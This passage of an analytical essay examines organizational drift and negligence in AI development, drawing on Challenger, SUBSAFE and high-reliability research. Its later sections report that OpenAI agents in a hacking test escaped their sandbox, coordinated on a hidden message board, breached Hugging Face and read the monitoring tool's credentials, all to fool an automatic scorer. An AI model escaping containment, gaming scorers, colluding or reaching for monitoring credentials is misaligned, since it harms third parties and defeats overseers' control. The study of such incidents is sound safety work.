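Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) offer the fullest application of this research to frontier developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that AI companies may be heading for failure "not through negligence or malice" but through ordinary organizational life. A company could complete every test in its safety framework and still drift, because the drift happens inside the tests and reviews, as it did at NASA. They identify four mechanisms and look for each in AI.

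The first is production pressure. A handful of companies are competing to be first while the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security. Barkett and colleagues say this has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who want caution must now justify it. The competition is plain, but they offer little evidence for the reversal, which is a claim about what happens in meetings. Of the four works they cite, three date from 2014 to 2018, before the present race began, and one of those three is a mathematical model.

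Prior success also gives false assurance. Companies treat good benchmark scores and trouble-free releases as evidence of safety, and each release that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. The shuttle arithmetic applies even more strongly here, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and produce fresh evidence of safety for each generation. They also cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that was a very visible failure. Normalization would be a developer dismissing incidents like it.

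As evidence of structural secrecy, they point out that safety teams, product teams and executives work separately and under different incentives, and that several safety researchers have resigned publicly. The resignations fit Vaughan's concept only loosely, because she was describing information that lost its force as it moved up the hierarchy. Researchers who leave because their company puts products ahead of safety are usually complaining that its leaders understood the concern and overruled it, which is closer to recklessness.

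The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to the certification of the 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the certifying. They add that the knowledge needed to check frontier models accumulates inside the companies that build them. This describes weak oversight rather than erosion, because AI never had a strong regulator.

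Barkett and colleagues also claim that AI companies face all four mechanisms at once, while in earlier disasters the mechanisms "appeared singly". But their own account of Challenger includes two of them, and Vaughan's adds structural secrecy, so the situation of AI companies looks less exceptional than Barkett and colleagues suggest.

The larger weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they have no direct proof that a drift is under way, because the complete record of one exists only after the disaster. They write that "consistency is not proof", since resignations and rewritten safety policies could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI companies think and publish far more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They answer that awareness will not prevent drift if the organization stays the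 same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### The organizations nobody investigated

Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The recurring themes were production pressure, organizational culture, a growing tolerance of risk, and the absence of bad consequences when people broke the rules. Barkett and colleagues take this as a sign that drift is a general feature of hazardous work, not just of NASA.

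The review makes it unlikely that the pattern Vaughan described was peculiar to one agency. But researchers who study normalization of deviance tend to look where they expect to find it, often in organizations that have had an accident. Suppose that of 1,000 organizations doing hazardous work, 750 drift and eight have a disaster, and that drifting has no effect on safety. On average, six of those eight will have drifted. Investigators will find years of ignored warnings in three-quarters of the disasters and will probably conclude that drift causes them. To discover their mistake, they would have to examine the 992 organizations that had no disaster.

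NASA's managers made the same mistake with temperature by looking only at the damaged flights. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure.

Still, drift probably has some effect. Engineers can trace the physical steps from accepted O-ring damage to the Challenger explosion without comparing NASA to other space agencies. But the case studies do not measure how much drift increases risk. Someone who learns that an AI company has relaxed a safety rule several times without harm has reason to worry, but cannot tell from Challenger whether the risk has doubled or barely changed.

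### People who were warned

Barkett and colleagues write that normalization of deviance "does not require villains", and that the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe. This may be too generous to them. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failed joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of human life. His colleague Robert Ebeling began an October memo about delays to the seal task force with "HELP!" The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". In a later edition of his book, Perrow similarly complained that Vaughan had used culture to explain an exercise of power by managers over engineers.

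Vaughan's defenders can answer that these documents stand out now because everyone knows what happened next. In 1985 they were among many warnings about many parts of an experimental vehicle, and the same engineers had previously agreed that it was safe to fly. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. This answer is more convincing for the years of gradual acceptance than for the night before the launch. That night, the people who knew the joint best gave managers a specific warning about the launch, and Thiokol at first suggested only waiting until noon or the afternoon.

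The idea of drift is also harder to apply to an industry with few settled norms, because nobody can deviate from a standard that does not exist. NASA had a written rule that such a part must have a backup, and the waiver shows exactly when it set the rule aside. An AI company that releases a model after two weeks of testing may be breaking no rule. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but the problem they describe is different from drift and closer to Hand's point that a whole industry can lag behind. The objection also has limits, because some standards do exist. Computer security has well-established rules about isolating dangerous programs, and outsiders can measure a developer against the safety framework it has published.

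### How drift becomes negligence

People who drift into unsafe practice can still be negligent. Drift explains how they came to take too little care, and negligence is the judgment that they did, however sincere they were. The presidential commission seems to have seen no conflict between the two. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous.

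Hand's formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose waiting a day would have cost $5 million and losing a shuttle and its crew would cost $3 billion. Waiting was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 600, and the engineers were describing a much larger risk.

Drift matters more to a charge of recklessness, because someone who has received the same warning many times without any harm following may no longer see it as a warning. Drift can therefore turn recklessness into negligence over the years without making anyone safer. It also spreads the blame, since the people who made the first exception have often left by the time of the accident.

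A fifth version of the Tarn case shows the difficulty. Tarn's first model switches off alarms in one test run out of forty. The engineers are worried, the executives debate it for a week, and the release goes well. The next model does it in two runs and also causes no trouble. When the third does it in three, a reviewer writes "consistent with previous models" and the group moves on. Unlike in the reckless version, no executive weighs the danger and accepts it. Everyone in the meeting cares whether people die. But a competent outsider who saw the three results together would ask why the number kept rising, and would want the six-week fix made before the release.

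## The view that careless developers will be corrected or will get by

Tarn's carelessness might not lead to disaster. The winter storm might miss the region, or an electricity company might notice in time that its alarms are dead and switch to another supplier. Some writers accept that AI developers are often careless but doubt that catastrophe will follow. They think the technical problem may be solvable despite many mistakes, or that small accidents and unhappy customers will force companies to improve before a large accident happens. Others point to organizations that have run dangerous machinery for decades with very few disasters.

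### Getting by with modest effort

Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fool's post suggested that humanity, having no real hope of survival, should aim to die with dignity. Holden Karnofsky replied the next year with *Success without dignity*. He imagines a future in which the research community worried about misaligned AI stops growing, gains no influence and makes no surprising discoveries. Companies evade safety standards, and even the best ones employ "lots of incompetent and/or reckless people". Even then, he thinks the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is above 10%.

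In his account, developers first have to build AI systems that are about as capable as people and do not seek power. He thinks this could be extremely hard or no problem at all. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor wants, and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. A system with only human-level ability might be unable to fool even a basic audit. Companies also have commercial reasons to take some precautions, such as attacking their own models to find behavior that could get them sued.

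Somebody will later build a more powerful system or take less care with one. Karnofsky hopes that by then trustworthy AI systems will greatly outnumber dangerous ones and will be doing alignment research, finding security holes and helping to enforce standards. One big success might be enough, such as a cheap alignment method that also works on stronger systems, or a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act.

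He considers three objections: AI might leap far beyond its supervisors, human-level ability might come with ambitious aims, and a few misaligned systems might do fatal damage even when heavily outnumbered. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three were wrong, so 10% is a modest estimate.

It is also not a comforting one, since it is compatible with a takeover risk of nearly 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reaching a point where "our survival hinges on luck", and Karnofsky says he does not want anyone to relax. He compares society's defenses to a bed net with gaping holes, which may still prevent malaria. Instead of a single plan he proposes a playbook of alignment research, safety standards, better security, and support for AI companies that are both careful and successful.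 Each can help a little even if the others go badly. (He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.)

An imperfect safeguard may work for a short time and still fail over several years. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues similarly that there is no safe way of "muddling through" without perfect safeguards, even if AI improves gradually. Karnofsky answers that an early advantage for trustworthy systems could reinforce itself. This is possible, but only if the first systems are trustworthy.

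In 2023, Karnofsky found it encouraging that developers did little training that rewarded a model for the outcome of a long task, because such training can teach the model to fool whoever judges the result. He guessed that they would do more of it, and they now use it heavily. They have also built early versions of some defenses he hoped for, such as Anthropic's monitors of a model's internal activity.

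### Correction through slow adoption and small accidents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more confident argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. A laboratory can invent a better model in months, but a hospital may need years to reorganize its work around one.

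Safety is one reason AI is adopted slowly. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to learn from failures like this and to require that an AI system work well on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A careless developer would then lose sales long before its product could do enormous damage.

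Bostrom's treacherous turn is a difficulty for this view, because a system that behaves well while the stakes are low would pass all those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and use. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Their reassurance therefore depends partly on rejecting a premise that Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept.

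Self-driving cars show how correction can work. In July 2023 the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that companies had significant incentives to cut corners and that regulations did not meaningfully limit them. That October, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet to the curb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), Cruise paid her roughly $10 million, California regulators fined the company after concluding it had been less than truthful, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its license did much to put Cruise behind its more careful rival, Waymo.

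Correction can take several attempts. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company identified a software fault and issued a recall, but Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Austin officials found more incidents after an earlier software update.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for learning by trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that refuses to try anything until someone proves it safe misses the small errors that would have taught it how to reduce the dangers it already faces. The usual reply is that trial and error fails when an error kills everyone, because no one is left to learn from it.

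How far the reply applies to AI depends on how many small accidents come before a large one. Suppose it takes twenty accidents to make a developer change its habits. If one accident in a thousand is catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe among those twenty is about 2%. If one in twenty is catastrophic, the chance is 64%. A robotaxi can hurt only the people near it, so its makers are much closer to the first case. Nobody knows what share of accidents with frontier models would be catastrophic, but that share probably rises as the models become more capable.

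Correcting careless developers also requires people to be able to see what went wrong. Investigators could examine the robotaxi, the pedestrian's injuries and the road, while the auditors in Critch and Russell's X-corp story had only a system they could not analyze. Insurers can push companies toward safety by charging careless ones more, but Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that some AI catastrophes would be uninsurable.

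### Where slow adoption gives no protection

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a 2026 essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption, which can require an organization such as a hospital to reorganize. They propose to deal with misuse through resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began spreading across the internet, for example, engineers improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid people to report security flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Governments could require better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials to guard against biological attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI.

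Resilience has a particular advantage if some developers will always be careless, because measures such as patching hospital computers help whichever company made the mistake. A policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands fails once a single company lets one get out. Kapoor and Narayanan add that openly available models are only months behind the best ones anyway.

But somebody has to do the patching. In World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." His later essay with Kapoor gives much less reason to think so. They call the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

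Slow adoption also does not slow a developer's use of its own models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, so no cautious customer had a chance to reject them. But that incident was visible and survivable, which makes it the kind of accident a normal industry should learn from.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of much faster progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society is transformed. In their view, existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and resilience is the most neglected defense. Their optimism is therefore more conditional than a prediction that markets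 and regulators will solve the problems.

Slow institutions can also be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that many catastrophic risks call for social remedies, such as easing political tensions or restraining dangerous actors, which take time and openness. Racing to build more powerful AI reduces both. If a legislature takes five years to respond to an accident, a hospital's equally slow adoption of AI gives little protection against dangers that arise outside hospitals.

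Critics also doubt that Narayanan and Kapoor are good judges of the pace of change. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that these predictions have already been proved wrong or soon will be. It grants, however, that they are probably closer to right about whether the labor market will still be recognizable in 2035. They could be right about that even if they underestimated what AI will be able to do, because workplaces can be slow to change.

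### Organizations that stay careful

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began studying organizations that ran hazardous technologies for long periods and seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than expected. They called these high-reliability organizations, and their examples included air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

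An aircraft carrier launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and bombs, with a crew that is largely very young and constantly changing. Its hierarchy is strict on paper, but the Berkeley group found that when flying got busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The Navy also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. When a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might suck it in, officers sent all the airborne planes to bases on land until someone found it, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

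The Navy became this reliable over decades of accidents. In 1954 naval aviation lost 776 aircraft. In 1967 a rocket fired accidentally on the deck of the *Forrestal* and started a fire that killed 134 people. The Navy redesigned its decks, standardized its procedures and improved its training over those decades, and none of the accidents came close to destroying it. Carriers are therefore good evidence that an organization can become very careful, but not that it can do so without having serious accidents first.

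The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, also began after a disaster, the sinking of the nuclear submarine *Thresher* during a deep dive off New England on April 10, 1963, which killed all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater, which shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Before the dive, a shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of them substandard, but it did not test the rest. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard.

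SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that help it surface if water gets in. For those parts it is very strict:

- The Navy requires recorded proof, from measurements or tests that someone else can check, that each part meets its specification. It will not certify a submarine on an engineer's assurance.
- Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document the work and prove again that the system is sound.
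- The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement. A separate technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and a separate safety office checks that people have followed the rules.
- Auditors inspect each submarine before certification and regularly inspect the shipyards. Staff go over the loss of the *Thresher* in their annual training.

NASA lacked this separation when its shuttle managers waived the rule requiring a backup seal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later held up SUBSAFE as an example for the agency.

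Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan gave Congress the SUBSAFE program's record in 2003. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost no submarine certified under the program and one that was not certified, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard.

This comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect, because many of the sixteen were primitive boats from before the Second World War. Between the end of that war and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in eighteen years: one to a fire, one to a collision and the *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Submarines have also improved in ways unrelated to SUBSAFE, so the program can't be credited with preventing all ten losses, but it would be surprising if it had prevented none of them.

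The most striking success of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, involved a careless crew. In January 2005 the submarine *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at high speed. The officers had planned the voyage badly and had not taken the basic precaution of checking other charts on board, which showed a hazard nearby. One sailor died and many were hurt, but the inner hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface. Safeguards that other people had built and checked years earlier saved the rest of the crew.

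An AI company could copy much of this for sandboxes, access controls and monitoring, but not yet for alignment, because there is no equivalent test to the pressure test for a weld.

### Sagan's near misses

A good accident record can also come from luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked at how the United States had handled its nuclear weapons. Because there had been no accidental nuclear war, he expected the research on high reliability to explain the record well, but he changed his mind after studying the archives.

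On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, which signaled fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his headlights flashing.

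Three days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had run a training tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

Sagan argued that safeguards had caused some of the danger, since every added alarm can go off by mistake. He also found that the military had learned less from near misses than it should have, because the people involved had reasons to hide them or explain them away. He concluded that Perrow's account of normal accidents fit the evidence better than the Berkeley group's.

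Defenders of the Berkeley research can answer that people did catch these errors, as one would expect in a reliable organization. Even if the fighters had taken off from Wisconsin, several more things would have had to go wrong to start a war. But an officer who reaches a runway in time may be well trained, lucky or both, and we can't tell which from the absence of a war. To judge an AI company that has never had a serious accident, an outsider would need to know about its near misses and what it did after each one, but the company has an obvious reason to keep those quiet.

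### What an AI company would have to change

Raymond Arnold, who works at the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, asked in 2023 what it would take for an AI company to become this reliable. He had in mind companies that plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, a plan much like the one in the step-by-step reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He argued that even if the technical side works, the plan fails unless the people in charge ask before each step whether the next system is safe to run, and are really prepared to stop indefinitely. Senior engineers have to be ready to stop too, since they can take what they know to another company.

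Pausing development is hard for mundane reasons. Hundreds of employees would have nothing to do and would worry about their jobs, and managers would put off the awkward conversation with them. Some researchers would keep making the model more capable because nobody had given them other work, and others would leave for a competitor. The Navy does not have this last problem, because a sailor who dislikes its safety rules cannot take a submarine's design to a rival navy and resume work there.

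Changing a company's habits also takes a long time. Arnold found that Genesis Health System, an Iowa hospital group, reported far fewer serious safety failures after eight years of work on its management and culture, though he was not sure he believed the figures. Change is easier in hospitals because mistakes are usually obvious and nobody wants to kill a patient. AI companies that began such a program when he wrote would be less than halfway through it now.

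Arnold thought a company had to make reliability one of its top three priorities, and that people at AI companies seemed to put it in their top seven. He admitted that he based this mostly on his own experience of trying to change organizations. He didn't consider his own employer highly reliable. Its programmers had once broken LessWrong's front page on Petrov Day, which honors a Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false. He wrote that this hardly mattered for a website, but that a team building powerful AI would need a very different culture.

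Some readers thought he had picked the wrong comparisons. One suggested that AI companies have more in common with chip designers and makers of self-driving cars, which build new products in stages, employ large separate teams to find faults, and release products under limited conditions first. Another described a relative's high-security laboratory, which handled the COVID virus. Staff had to complete about a month of safety training and pass an exam, but they still put off changing the filters in their protective suits because nothing bad had happened yet.

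Another reader doubted that companies can develop such a culture without outside pressure, and predicted that government regulation would be behind almost any company's excellent risk management. SUBSAFE partly supports this. The Navy wrote the rules itself, but the private shipyards that build its submarines face outside pressure, because the Navy can refuse to certify the vessels. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is ready.

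## How careful AI developers are in practice

Outsiders rarely see how carefully a frontier developer decides that a model is safe to test or release. The main exception is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff had noticed beforehand and what they did about it, and some employees talked to reporters. OpenAI's conduct is therefore much better documented than its rivals', and a company that published less might look better without being more careful.

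### The warnings and the decisions

While taking a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, said the agents could already produce answers to the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

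In a technical report released on August 26, OpenAI gave this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no change to its tests |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
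| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service that supplies them with software | They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told its manufacturer about the flaw |
| July 7 | Nothing new | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
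| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised another alarm, which staff traced to the same kind of test | About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | Nothing new | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the July 7 restart. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack for another week. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on July 19, but this did not stop the agents at once. By the time responders began shutting the tests down that day, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's own stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

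### An unknown flaw in an unreleased model

OpenAI has a serious case that this was an honest error. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Responders had already blocked an earlier flaw in the same software, and the agents then discovered a different one. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards on purpose, because they would have prevented the test from measuring the model's full hacking ability.

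Part of the failure was also technical, and more care might not have fixed it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed of models earning rewards by cheating, but some get through. When it reviewed its records, it found that such cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the prototype. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious goals of its own.

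Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If three leading developers made much the same mistake, OpenAI's precautions may have been normal for the industry, though, as Hand pointed out, a whole industry can lag in adopting safeguards.

That the flaw was unknown is a weaker excuse than it seems. OpenAI was running the test, called ExploitGym, to find out whether its models could discover and exploit software flaws. A competent expert would expect a capable hacker to look for flaws in the sandbox too, and would not let containment depend so heavily on one program having none. The fact that the prototype was never meant for customers is also little excuse, since a model without the usual safeguards needs a stronger sandbox than a finished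 product does.

The agents' motive was also partly foreseeable. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent's first attempt to attack the software service, on May 8, had also begun with a task it could not complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of causes.

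OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. But Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the break-in. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

### Precautions that OpenAI already had

The argument for negligence depends on precautions that were already available. OpenAI had long used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought, but mostly for agents that write code for its own staff, not for research tests. OpenAI claims that its present system would have caught the agents in time, but this claim benefits from hindsight because the company has improved its ability to detect exactly this behavior since July. Still, OpenAI could have applied its existing monitoring to the prototype,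 which was running without other safeguards.

Removing a shared login would have been an even easier precaution. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login for the software service. Responders removed it from new workloads within about a day of the July 5 discovery, which suggests that the burden of the precaution, in Hand's sense, was small.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls in its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. This is weaker evidence of negligence, since some of those controls would have spoiled a test of the models' most dangerous capabilities.

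The July 7 restart looks worse than the June 27 decision. Hacking tests set off security alarms, so on-call staff had some reason to think the June alert was routine. By July 5, responders knew that agents had taken over an internal system. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the tests off for another two weeks would have cost $3 million and that a break-in at another company would do $30 million of damage. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than ten percentage points. Hindsight makes that easy to believe, so the estimate has to rest on what OpenAI knew on July 7. It knew that the agents could find flaws nobody else had found and that they had kept control of the system for more than a week. It had closed the holes it knew about but had little reason to be confident that there were no others.

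Some employees describe something closer to recklessness. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, two of them emailed top executives months before the break-in because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. Outside security researchers also said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal messages. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

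These emails are strong evidence because they were written before the attack and Times reporters saw them. They also show that people with the power to act were told of the concern. But a general warning about monitoring is less specific than the Thiokol engineers' warning about cold O-rings, and an executive could have received it without expecting agents to attack another company. Whether the executives were reckless depends on how precisely the emails described the danger and whether anyone investigated it. One security expert told Scientific American that letting an agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

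### What some staff knew and response leaders did not

An internal team saw the message board in May, and responders traced the June 27 alert to it. WIRED also reports that OpenAI acknowledged employees had noticed the board months before the attack. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This closely resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because the information could have failed to reach those leaders without anyone hiding it.

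The way OpenAI divided up the work probably contributed. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as one of misalignment. A security team that finds an intruder asks how it got in and closes the gap, and OpenAI's responders did this competently in early July. Alignment researchers would have been more likely to ask why agents working on separate tasks had started helping one another. The agents set up a new message board on July 8, so closing the gap had not dealt with the behavior.

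The delay also affected the models themselves. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on June 11 OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could read messages left by its predecessors. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply during the run, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Some of those attempts had earned rewards, which made them more likely to recur. Decisive action on the May sighting might have closed a security hole and kept a later model from learning this behavior.

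As with NASA's O-rings, staff met each problem, fixed or explained it, and carried on. But NASA's drift took years, while less than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the break-in. NASA also formally accepted a growing amount of damage, whereas nothing OpenAI has published shows anyone deciding that unauthorized contact between agents was acceptable. The German wiki case is the best evidence that some staff had become used to such behavior, because unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the swarm for weeks. It is unclear whether the people who handled the June alert were among them.

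An investigator would need to know what the on-call staff were thinking on June 27 to tell whether they recognized a serious danger and accepted it, failed to ask an obvious question, or made a reasonable judgment from the little information they had. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR and Redwood could not provide this reasoning because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, after most of the important decisions.

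OpenAI's failure to foresee the first flaw can reasonably be called an honest error. The restart on July 7 is much harder to describe that way, because by then different parts of the company had between them seen the message board, the unauthorized internet access and the takeover of an internal service. Drift may explain why nobody put these facts together. As with the shuttle, that would not by itself rule out negligence, because a reasonable developer would have made sure that someone could put them together.

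### What OpenAI changed

By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It is moving risky tests into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for an escape. It has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to alert staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes.

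In the most interesting change, OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing. NASA also normally placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, but reversed it the night before the Challenger launch.

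Much of the plan was unfinished in August. OpenAI was still developing tools for stopping tests across the whole company and defining which kinds of behavior staff must report upward and who may order a pause. Those are ordinary management questions, and a diligent developer would have settled them before giving agents a hacking test with the safeguards off. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting that its incident process needed this much work, but the admission also supports the case that the process had been inadequate.

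Developers can monitor a model by reading its reasoning only if the model writes it down in a form people can follow. On September 1 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a training technique that made its Astra model more capable but harder to understand. *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (Lovely, 2026) calls this the most forbidden technique in the field and quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who thought it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI has said that Astra is harder to monitor. A company can have good reasons for such a design, but OpenAI adopted this one weeks after promising to rely more on monitoring, so it needs to explain how it will compensate for the reduced monitoring.

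### Departures and a disputed reorganization

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models might cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, the month of the break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) added on August 18 that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. A reorganization can keep the same people doing the same work under another name or leave nobody clearly responsible for it. The team's name matters less than whether a group with enough staff still has the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's technical report, published the following week, says that an internal Safety Advisory Group still oversees the company's Preparedness Framework and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises safety from outside management.

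On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang, the third, says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given it to her for recruiting work and that she had asked IT to remove it.

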